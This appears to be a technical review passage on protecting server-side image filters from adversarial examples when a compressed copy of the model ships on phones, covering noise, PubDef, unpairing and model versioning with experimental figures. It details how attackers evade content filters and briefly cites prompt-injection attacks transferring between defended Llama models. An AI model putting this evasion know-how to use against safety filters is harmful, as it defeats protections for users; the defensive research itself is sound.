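Returning only labels offers little protection once a near-copy of the server's model is released, because the attacker can get scores and gradients for almost the same function from the phone. The released model didn't help P-RGF against Google's AutoML, which returned only labels, but the missing scores can't fully explain that result, since Prior-OPT shows that a guided attack can work with labels alone.

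### Random noise and unstable gradients

The server can add a little random noise to each picture before classifying it. The answers to two nearly identical queries then differ partly by chance, so an attacker can't easily tell whether a small change helped. In *PUBDEF*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested a 2021 version of this defence on CIFAR-10 against the score-based Square Attack.

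Without noise, an attack using 1,000 queries per picture reduced an ordinary model's accuracy from 96.3% to 0.2%. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, accuracy under attack was 53.2%, and with noise of 0.02 it was 66.2%. The noise also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures, to 92.0% and 89.2% respectively. At the higher setting, the model makes nearly three times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures as it does without noise.

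Noise probably wouldn't undo a transferred picture. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, they move it a Euclidean distance of about 1.7 in the direction they chose. Noise of 0.02 typically moves the picture only about 0.02 along that direction. The noise could disrupt P-RGF's measurements, but an attacker with a near-copy of the model hardly needs them.

A provider can also train the server model so that its gradients are of little use to an attacker. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained classifiers by letting them guess labels and rewarding correct guesses. For a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 5% to 56%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2–3 points. The gradients were small and kept changing direction, so PGD couldn't follow them.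 As with other forms of gradient masking, adversarial images crafted on an ordinarily trained surrogate still fooled the model. Adding adversarial training improved results against transfer attacks as well.

### PubDef: training against transfer from public models

To defend against transfer attacks, the developers of both detectors recommend adding ensemble adversarial training, in which the provider trains the server model on adversarial examples crafted on several other models. Chen and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 ResNet50. FGSM pictures from a separately trained network fooled the ordinary model 73.8% of the time and the defended model 14.4% of the time. But the defended model also got 14.6% of unaltered pictures wrong, compared with 7.8% for the ordinary model.

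PubDef applies a similar idea with a much smaller loss of accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker can download any public model for the task, but can't train or fine-tune one, and can't run a query attack because other defences prevent it. The attacker then chooses only which public model and which attack algorithm to use, so s models and a algorithms give s × a choices.

Sitawarin and colleagues treat this as a game in which the provider's score is the server model's accuracy under attack. In a simple version, the provider trains a separate model against each possible attack and picks one at random to classify the picture. Each model does well against the attack it was trained on, but the provider can't know which attack is coming. With four public models and PGD as the only attack algorithm, the provider gets 73.0% accuracy when both sides choose at random with the best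 probabilities.

In the second version, the provider trains one model with parameters θ against all the attacks at once:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ ℒ(f_θ(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ ℒ(f_θ(xᵢ), y) ].

Here xᵢ is the picture after attack i, and πᵢ is how often the provider expects that attack. With equal weights, the single model's accuracy was between 90.4% and 96.3% against the four attacks, so training one model on all the attacks worked much better than choosing at random among specialist models. PubDef relies on rules of thumb because no known method finds the best strategies efficiently in this version. Picking one attack at random for each training step usually worked as well as more elaborate methods.

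The formula resembles ordinary adversarial training, except that the altered pictures come from fixed public models. They don't depend on θ, so the provider can make them all in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 passes through the data take about half as long with PubDef as with adversarial training.

PubDef's robustness depends heavily on which public models it trains against. The researchers sorted these models into four groups by training method: normal training, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget, and training to withstand corruptions such as blur. PubDef uses one model from each group, usually the most robust, but replaces it if attacks from another model do more damage. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the ℓ2 group lowered accuracy under the strongest attack by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption group lowered it by 31.7.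 Training against all 24 public models instead of four gained only about one point. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the researchers used three groups because they found almost no public ℓ2 models.

PubDef's reported accuracy is its accuracy under the most damaging of 264 attacks, one for each combination of 24 public models and 11 algorithms.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary model | Best adversarially trained model | PubDef |
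|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No attack | 96.3% | 85.3% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Strongest transfer attack | 0.0% | 68.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | No attack | 81.5% | 68.8% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Strongest transfer attack | 0.0% | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | No attack | 80.4% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | Strongest transfer attack | 0.0% | 36.2% | 63.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 62% for the last figure, which matches a slightly different way of training.) PubDef trained against only three or four of the 264 attacks but generalised well to the others. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred changes occupy only a small part of the space within the perturbation budget, and that a few examples can cover most of that part.

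PubDef is much weaker against other attacks. A white-box PGD attack with enough steps reduces its accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries of Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. On ImageNet, the figures were 32.3% and 57.6%. Adding noise of 0.02 raised PubDef's CIFAR-10 accuracy after 1,000 queries to 79.8%, slightly above the 78.9% of the adversarially trained model with the same noise. But the noise also lowered PubDef's accuracy on ordinary pictures to 88.9%, which removed most of its lead over the adversarially trained model (85.0% with noise).

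The PubDef tests used 24 public models for each dataset. None was a compressed copy of the PubDef model, so the tests don't cover a provider that releases one. Sitawarin and colleagues say that PubDef is suitable only if the model's parameters stay secret. An 8-bit copy reveals nearly all of them, so PGD pictures made with one would probably reduce a PubDef server's accuracy to near zero.

A provider could instead compress an ordinary model for the phones and train the PubDef server against that released model, since many attackers will use it as their starting surrogate. On ImageNet, PubDef kept 70.6% accuracy under the attacks it had trained against, compared with 63.0% overall. This approach would change how the server model is trained, which the security game of Hong and colleagues rules out. Nobody seems to have tested it, and an attacker who fine-tunes the released model or uses it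 to guide queries would fall outside PubDef's assumptions.

### A second model that stays on the server

The provider could also run a second, unreleased model on the server and refuse a picture if either model flags it. An attacker with a copy of the first model would then have to make a picture that also evades the second, without having a copy of it.

How much a second model helps depends on how much it differs from the released one. Pictures made with PGD often transfer between separately trained ResNet50s, so a second ResNet50 would miss many of them. A vision transformer might do better, but newer attacks transfer well even between the two architectures, at least with larger budgets. An attacker could also craft the picture against both the released model and a public transformer.

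The closest experimental evidence comes from Sitawarin and colleagues, who tested DVERGE and TRS, two methods that train several models to have different weaknesses and then combine their outputs. On CIFAR-10, DVERGE kept only 33.4% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack, and TRS 30.1%. Adding adversarial training raised these to 59.6% and 66.7%, still below the 68.8% of a single adversarially trained model. Even models trained to differ apparently share many weaknesses. Refusing a picture when either model flags it is stricter than combining their outputs, so it might work better than these methods did.

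An unreleased PubDef model would be a good candidate for the second check, because it resists transfer from models it wasn't trained against and its parameters would stay secret. The provider would have to pay to run two models, and honest users would face more refusals. If each model wrongly refuses 1% of ordinary pictures, the two together could refuse up to 2%.

In the table below, "no effect" means that the defence has nothing to act on, and "untested" means that no experiment on that combination seems to exist. Any comment after "untested" is an inference.

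| Defence | Transfer from an unrelated surrogate | Transfer from the released model | Queries guided by the released model | Attack on the device's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits and bans | No effect on a single upload | No effect on a single upload | Untested; must react within about 14 queries if the release is a near-copy | No effect |
| Detection with 50 neighbours | No effect | No effect | Untested; can't react before the 51st query | No effect |
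| Blacklight | No effect | No effect | Untested; detected 81% of simulated PGD attacks with exact gradients | No effect |
| Labels without scores | No effect | No effect | Tested only on AutoML, where other obstacles also hindered the attack | No effect |
| Random noise on the server | Untested; probably little effect | Untested; probably little effect | Untested; worked well against unguided Square Attack | No effect |
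| Ensemble adversarial training | Tested; FGSM success fell from 73.8% to 14.4% | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| PubDef | Tested; 62–63% accuracy on ImageNet | Untested; probably fails if the release is a near-copy | Untested; weak even against unguided queries | Untested on a compressed copy; PubDef itself falls to 0% under white-box attack |
| Second, unreleased model | Untested; related methods did poorly without adversarial training | Untested; depends on how different the models are | Untested | No effect |
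| Adversarial training of the server model | Tested; much less damage | Tested; an 8-bit copy is still an excellent surrogate, but attacks probably do less damage | Tested; success with an 8-bit copy fell from 100% to 64% | Tested; robustness survives rounding but not retraining on ordinary pictures |

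## Can a provider release a model that helps the attacker less?

A provider can train the released model separately from the server model, or fine-tune it so that its gradients differ from the server model's. In December 2022, Hong and colleagues found that fine-tuning protected the server model almost completely when the released model was a full-sized CIFAR-10 network. Fine-tuning worked less well on compressed models and did little to stop PGD attacks on ImageNet.

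### Training the released model separately

The simplest solution is to release a wholly separate model. This gives attackers nothing new, but it requires a second dataset and training pipeline and may reduce accuracy. The photo host would need another collection of labelled explicit pictures. It could maintain accuracy by training a second large model and compressing it, but that is even more work.

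Reusing the data takes fewer resources but protects the server less. The newly trained ResNet50 in the main CIFAR-10 experiment was still a useful surrogate, with a PGD RFR of 0.66 and an FR of 82%. How well attacks transfer also seems to vary by chance between training runs. Another ResNet50 that Hong and colleagues trained from scratch, as a baseline for a later test, had an RFR of 0.91 and an FR of 95%. A provider that retrains should therefore measure how well attacks transfer before releasing a model, and could train several and release the one whose attacks transfer worst.

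Google published the exact model, Magika, that Gmail used to identify the type of an email attachment and send it to the right malware scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that changing 10 bytes of a file made this small network misidentify it about 90% of the time. When they crafted the changes on a version retrained with a different random seed, the changes fooled the original model 35% of the time. But an attacker who trained more versions and looked for changes that fooled all of them succeeded almost as often as one who attacked the original directly. Releasing a model with a different architecture also made attacks crafted on a single model less likely to transfer, but using a varied set of substitute models restored much of the attacker's success.

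### How similarity-unpairing works

Hong and colleagues propose similarity-unpairing, which starts from a trained model and fine-tunes it to resemble the server model less. Write f for the server model and f′ for the model being fine-tuned. The provider minimises

ℒ(f′(x), y) + λ · E[ C(f, f′) ],

where the first term keeps f′ accurate, C is a cosine similarity between the two models, and the weight λ sets how much the similarity counts. The researchers tried three versions of C, one for each of the similarity measures they had used to predict vulnerability: outputs, input gradients and activations.

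In the three-pixel picture from earlier, the server's gradient was (3, −2, 1) and the surrogate's was (2, −2, −1). Their cosine is 0.80, so at λ = 1 the gradient version of the penalty adds 0.80 to the loss. If fine-tuning changes the surrogate's gradient to (1, 2, 1), the cosine and the penalty are both zero, and a small step along that gradient no longer raises the server's loss.

The table shows the results of fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 ResNet50 for 20 epochs, a tenth of its original training, and using the fine-tuned model to attack the original.

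| Penalty on | Weight λ | Accuracy | FGSM, RFR | PGD-10, RFR | Average queries | FR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 91–92% | 0.83–0.84 | 1.00 | 29–46 | 99–100% |
| Outputs | 1.0 | 90% | 0.66 | 0.67 | 664 | 86% |
| Activations | 1.0 | 91% | 0.86 | 1.00 | 17 | 100% |
| Input gradients | 0.1 | 91% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 135 | 100% |
| Input gradients | 1.0 | 91% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 3,412 | 15% |
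| Input gradients | 10.0 | 72% | 0.22 | 0.86 | 192 | 97% |

The gradient penalty works best, as expected if attacks transfer because the models' gradients align. The output penalty probably achieves less because both models must still give the highest score to the correct class, which limits how far their outputs can diverge. The activation penalty does not help. A network may be able to satisfy it by changing which internal values carry which information and adjusting the final layer to match, which would leave its answers and input gradients largely unchanged.

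Of the gradient penalty weights tested, only 1.0 gave good protection. At 0.1 the model was just as accurate, but PGD transferred perfectly. At 10.0 the model lost 19 points of accuracy and became a good surrogate again. A provider who chose the weight by accuracy alone could easily release a model with no real protection.

Combining the output and gradient penalties added almost nothing, with a best FR of 14%. (The labels on the paper's two tables of combined penalties, for fine-tuning and for training from scratch, appear to be swapped, because each table matches the other's baseline.) Hong and colleagues also conclude that applying the penalty while training from scratch gives no better protection. Yet with a weight of 10, a model trained this way kept 89% accuracy and had a PGD RFR of only 0.04. They give no query results for this model, so the approach may be worth testing further for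 providers who can afford to train from scratch.

### Results on compressed models

The ResNet50 in those tests was as large as the server model, so it wouldn't suit a phone. Hong and colleagues therefore combined unpairing with each compression method. The table shows results without unpairing and with unpairing applied after compression.

| Released model | Accuracy | PGD-10, RFR | Average queries | FR |
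|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit | 91% → 91% | 1.00 → 0.31 | 14 → 1,132 | 100% → 74% |
| CIFAR-10, pruned | 88% → 91% | 1.00 → 0.46 | 20 → 881 | 100% → 81% |
| CIFAR-10, distilled ResNet18 | 88% → 84% | 0.70 → 0.37 | 752 → 2,337 | 85% → 43% |
| CIFAR-10, distilled NASNet | 82% → 88% | 0.40 → 0.41 | 1,714 → 1,114 | 62% → 78% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 93% → 92% | 0.76 → 0.35 | 580 → 1,173 | 89% → 75% |
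| CIFAR-10, SqueezeNet | 89% → 87% | 0.47 → 0.43 | 1,547 → 1,345 | 67% → 73% |
| ImageNet, 8-bit | 76% → 73% | 1.00 → 0.91 | 13 → 240 | 100% → 97% |
| ImageNet, pruned | 73% → 74% | 1.00 → 0.99 | 12 → 64 | 100% → 98% |
| ImageNet, once-for-all (2, 6, 7) | 75% → 74% | 1.00 → 0.98 | 28 → 220 | 100% → 97% |

On CIFAR-10, unpairing makes an 8-bit or pruned model about as safe to release as a newly trained ResNet50, with much less training. It also helps with the distilled ResNet18 and with MobileNetV2. NASNet and SqueezeNet were already poor surrogates, and P-RGF did somewhat better with them after unpairing. For NASNet, the extra training may explain this, because it raised accuracy by six points and a more accurate model may also be a better surrogate.

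On ImageNet, the fooling rate barely falls. Attacks on the 8-bit model average 240 queries, but if each failure again counts as 4,000 queries, the 3% of attacks that fail account for about 120 of those. Successful attacks then took roughly 125 queries each, about ten times as many as before. That increase would matter to a photo host that bans accounts after a few dozen refusals, but attackers can avoid queries altogether by crafting PGD pictures on the unpaired model, which still do 91% of the damage of a white-box attack.

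Hong and colleagues think that a higher learning rate or longer training would fix this, though they haven't shown it. After 25 epochs of unpairing on a full-sized ImageNet ResNet50, FGSM's RFR had fallen to 0.48, but PGD's was still about 0.9. Picture size may be part of the problem for query attacks. By Cheng and colleagues' formula, P-RGF relies entirely on the surrogate when the alignment is above about 0.078 on a CIFAR-10 picture, but on a picture of 224 × 224 pixels that threshold is only about 0.011. On the larger picture, unpairing would therefore have to bring the gradients much closer to a right angle before the released model stopped being useful to the attacker.

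### Why the order matters

Unpairing before or during compression mostly failed. When Hong and colleagues unpaired the CIFAR-10 ResNet50 and then rounded it to 8 bits, accuracy fell to 68%, and P-RGF still succeeded on 80% of pictures. When they unpaired before pruning, they could remove only 30% of the connections, instead of 50%, before accuracy dropped too far. On ImageNet, unpairing before pruning gave a PGD RFR of 0.94, slightly better than the 0.99 from unpairing last, but again with fewer connections removed.

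Joint quantisation trains a single set of parameters to have one gradient at full precision and a very different one when rounded to 8 bits. Accuracy at 8 bits fell to 47%, which is unsurprising because rounding to 8 bits normally changes a network very little. The scheme also trains the server model, which the security game doesn't allow. Accuracy with joint pruning was about 20%.

Distillation kept its accuracy but made the server more vulnerable. With a ResNet18 student, unpairing the teacher first raised P-RGF's fooling rate from 85% to 94%, and adding the penalty to the distillation loss had the same effect. With a NASNet student, the two methods raised the rate from 62% to 79% and 86%, respectively. According to the paper's text, all three orders can reduce vulnerability, but its table contradicts this.

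A likely reason is that a student copies its teacher's outputs, and an unpaired teacher still gives nearly the same outputs as the server model. The student can therefore learn those outputs without learning the teacher's unusual gradients. Joint training has a more direct conflict, because the closer the student's outputs are to the server's on a picture and all its neighbours, the closer their gradients must be too. Unpairing last avoids both problems because no later step can undo it.

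### Robust distillation

The provider could also use adversarially robust distillation, which trains the student to give the teacher's answer even when the picture has been altered to mislead it. Hong and colleagues compared this method with unpairing, using a ResNet18 student and an ordinary CIFAR-10 server model.

| Released ResNet18 | Accuracy | FGSM, RFR | PGD-10, RFR | Average queries | FR |
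|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 88% | 0.18 | 0.70 | 752 | 85% |
| Distillation, then unpairing | 84% | 0.12 | 0.37 | 2,337 | 43% |
| Robust distillation | 72% | 0.04 | 0.26 | 2,398 | 44% |

The two defences protect the server about equally well, but robust distillation lowers accuracy by 16 points and unpairing lowers it by four. However, a robust student should be harder to fool directly, which would help the people who use the app. Unpairing isn't designed to do this, and it may even help an attacker who targets other people's phones. If pictures made by running PGD on the released model rarely fool the server, a provider who checks a reported picture there will usually see it classified correctly and may not suspect an attack.

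A provider may be able to make a released model robust with less training. In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2024), three epochs of adversarial training brought compressed ordinary models to within about 5% of the robustness of fully adversarially trained ones. Such a model might also be a poor surrogate for an ordinary server model, which is untested but plausible given the results of Fenaux and colleagues. They found that robust surrogates were about 25 points less effective than ordinary ones against ordinary ImageNet targets. That is a larger benefit than unpairing has shown on ImageNet, as long as the attacker doesn't fine-tune the robustness away.

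### How safe is a fooling rate of 15%?

The best result for unpairing overstates how well it protects the server. P-RGF fooled the server on 15% of pictures with the unpaired ResNet50 as a surrogate, but on 28% with no surrogate. An attacker would do better to ignore the released model, so 28% is a fairer estimate of how low unpairing can bring the attack's success rate. (This is an inference, as the paper treats 15% as its best result.) By the security game's definition, the release then adds nothing for an attacker without other surrogates, which is all the provider set out to achieve. An attacker who can train their own ResNet50 still does much better.

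P-RGF shouldn't do worse with a bad surrogate than without one, because its weight on the surrogate falls to zero when alignment is negligible. It may have done so because alignment was low but still high enough for the attack to follow the surrogate. Errors in a surrogate's gradient tend to point the same way at each step, so they can build up and push the attack in the wrong direction, whereas errors in random estimates vary between steps and partly cancel. A better attack would go back to random directions when it was making no progress.

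The formula is flawed because its penalty is lowest when the cosine is −1, which favours a released model whose gradient points in the opposite direction to the server's. In the three-pixel example, that gradient would be (−3, 2, −1), and an attacker could recover the server's gradient by reversing every sign. P-RGF already reverses the signs when it measures a negative alignment, and a transfer attacker who suspected unpairing could do the same before crafting the picture.

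Zero alignment is therefore the safer aim, and the provider could pursue it by penalising the square of the cosine. This too is an inference, and nobody seems to have tested it. The model with 15% had probably ended up near zero, since a strongly opposed gradient would have helped P-RGF. Opposed gradients don't seem to explain why the fooling rate went back up to 97% at a weight of 10. Following an opposed gradient should lower the server's loss, yet PGD had an RFR of 0.86.

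The penalty may instead have changed the gradients mainly at unaltered pictures, where the provider computes it. FGSM uses only the gradient at the unaltered picture, and its RFR stayed at 0.22. PGD also uses gradients at altered pictures, where the two models' gradients may still be similar. The evidence is weak, because PGD also beats FGSM on some undefended surrogates. If this explanation is right, an attacker could weaken the defence by averaging the released model's gradient over many slightly altered pictures, as several newer transfer attacks already do.

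### Attackers who know about the defence

Hong and colleagues attacked their defended models with the same FGSM, PGD and P-RGF attacks as before, and left open whether stronger attacks could overcome unpairing. Nasr and colleagues seem to have published the only test with an attacker who adapts to the defence. They fine-tuned a public version of Magika for ten epochs with the gradient penalty, which hardly affected its accuracy. Transfer from that model alone became less effective. They then let the attacker make further versions of the released model with the same unpairing loss and craft files that fooled all of them. With more versions, the attacker could change far fewer bytes and still succeed 90% of the time. They conclude that a resourceful attacker can probably bypass the defence.

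This probably works because each version differs from the original in its own way. A change that fools all of them has to exploit something they share, and the server model is likely to share it too. However, the attacker in the test had major advantages, including the training code and data similar to the provider's. The researchers collected 20 million files to train their substitutes. Someone attacking a filter for explicit photos would find it harder to collect that much data, although fine-tuning needs less than training from scratch. They could also collect unlabelled pictures, use the released filter to label them, and train an ordinary network on the results. Nothing in that training would make the new network's gradients keep the unpairing.

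Nasr and colleagues ended up defending the server side. Before Gmail's private model reads a file, the system scrambles each block of 16 bytes with a secret key, using one round of AES encryption. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed even 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it. It may not suit a photo filter, because more rounds sharply reduced Magika's accuracy and the researchers doubt that the method would work for tasks with subtler patterns. The scrambling also changes how the provider trains the server model, so it falls outside the security game.

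### Releasing updated models

Phone apps receive updates, and an attacker can keep every old version. Hong and colleagues tested only one release at a time and left open whether several similar releases would increase the risk or break unpairing altogether.

A simple calculation shows why they might. Suppose the gradient of each release has a cosine of α with the server's, and the rest of each gradient is random. Averaging the gradients of n releases then gives a cosine of

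√n · α / √(1 + (n − 1)α²).

With α = 0.1, averaging ten releases gives an alignment of 0.30, enough to turn a weak surrogate into a useful one. An attacker would gain less from averaging real releases, because they come from the same server model and share many of their differences from it. If every release had an alignment of exactly zero, averaging would add nothing.

The closest experiments concern stolen server models. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) considers a provider who replaces the server model each time someone steals it, while the thief uses all the stolen versions to attack the new one. Changing only the random starting point or the order of the training data didn't make the versions different enough. The paper's method, hidden training, adds synthetic pictures to each version's training data. The photo host would choose a point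 in the network's feature space well away from any real picture, generate pictures whose features lie near that point, and label them "acceptable", the class that attackers aim for. Each version would use a different point, so its decision boundary would change in a different place.

For CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues trained 50 such models and picked a sequence of eight, choosing each one to resist attacks made on all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only from 92.1% to 91.4%. Targeted attacks crafted on a single version fooled another version 19% of the time on average, but an attack that combined all seven earlier versions fooled the eighth about 75% of the time. Adding a filter that looks for images crafted on earlier versions reduced that 75% to 22.5%. The researchers didn't test ImageNet because training so many candidates would have taken too many resources.

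Using the same defence for every release may also leave a weakness that all the releases share. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that attacks made on one purifier, a defence that cleans a picture before it reaches the classifier, transferred to other purifiers. For language models, *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* reports transfer between defended versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which are successive generations with related defences. Five further optimisation steps on Llama 3.1 raised the attack's success rate to 78.3%.

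A provider that has already released an 8-bit copy can't fix the problem by unpairing the next one, because attackers can keep using the old file. Hong and colleagues advise treating a server model as insecure if such a copy of it is in circulation. Replacing the server model would help only if the new one differs enough from the old. Hidden training is designed for that situation, but Ding and colleagues tested it with stolen full-sized models, not compressed copies.
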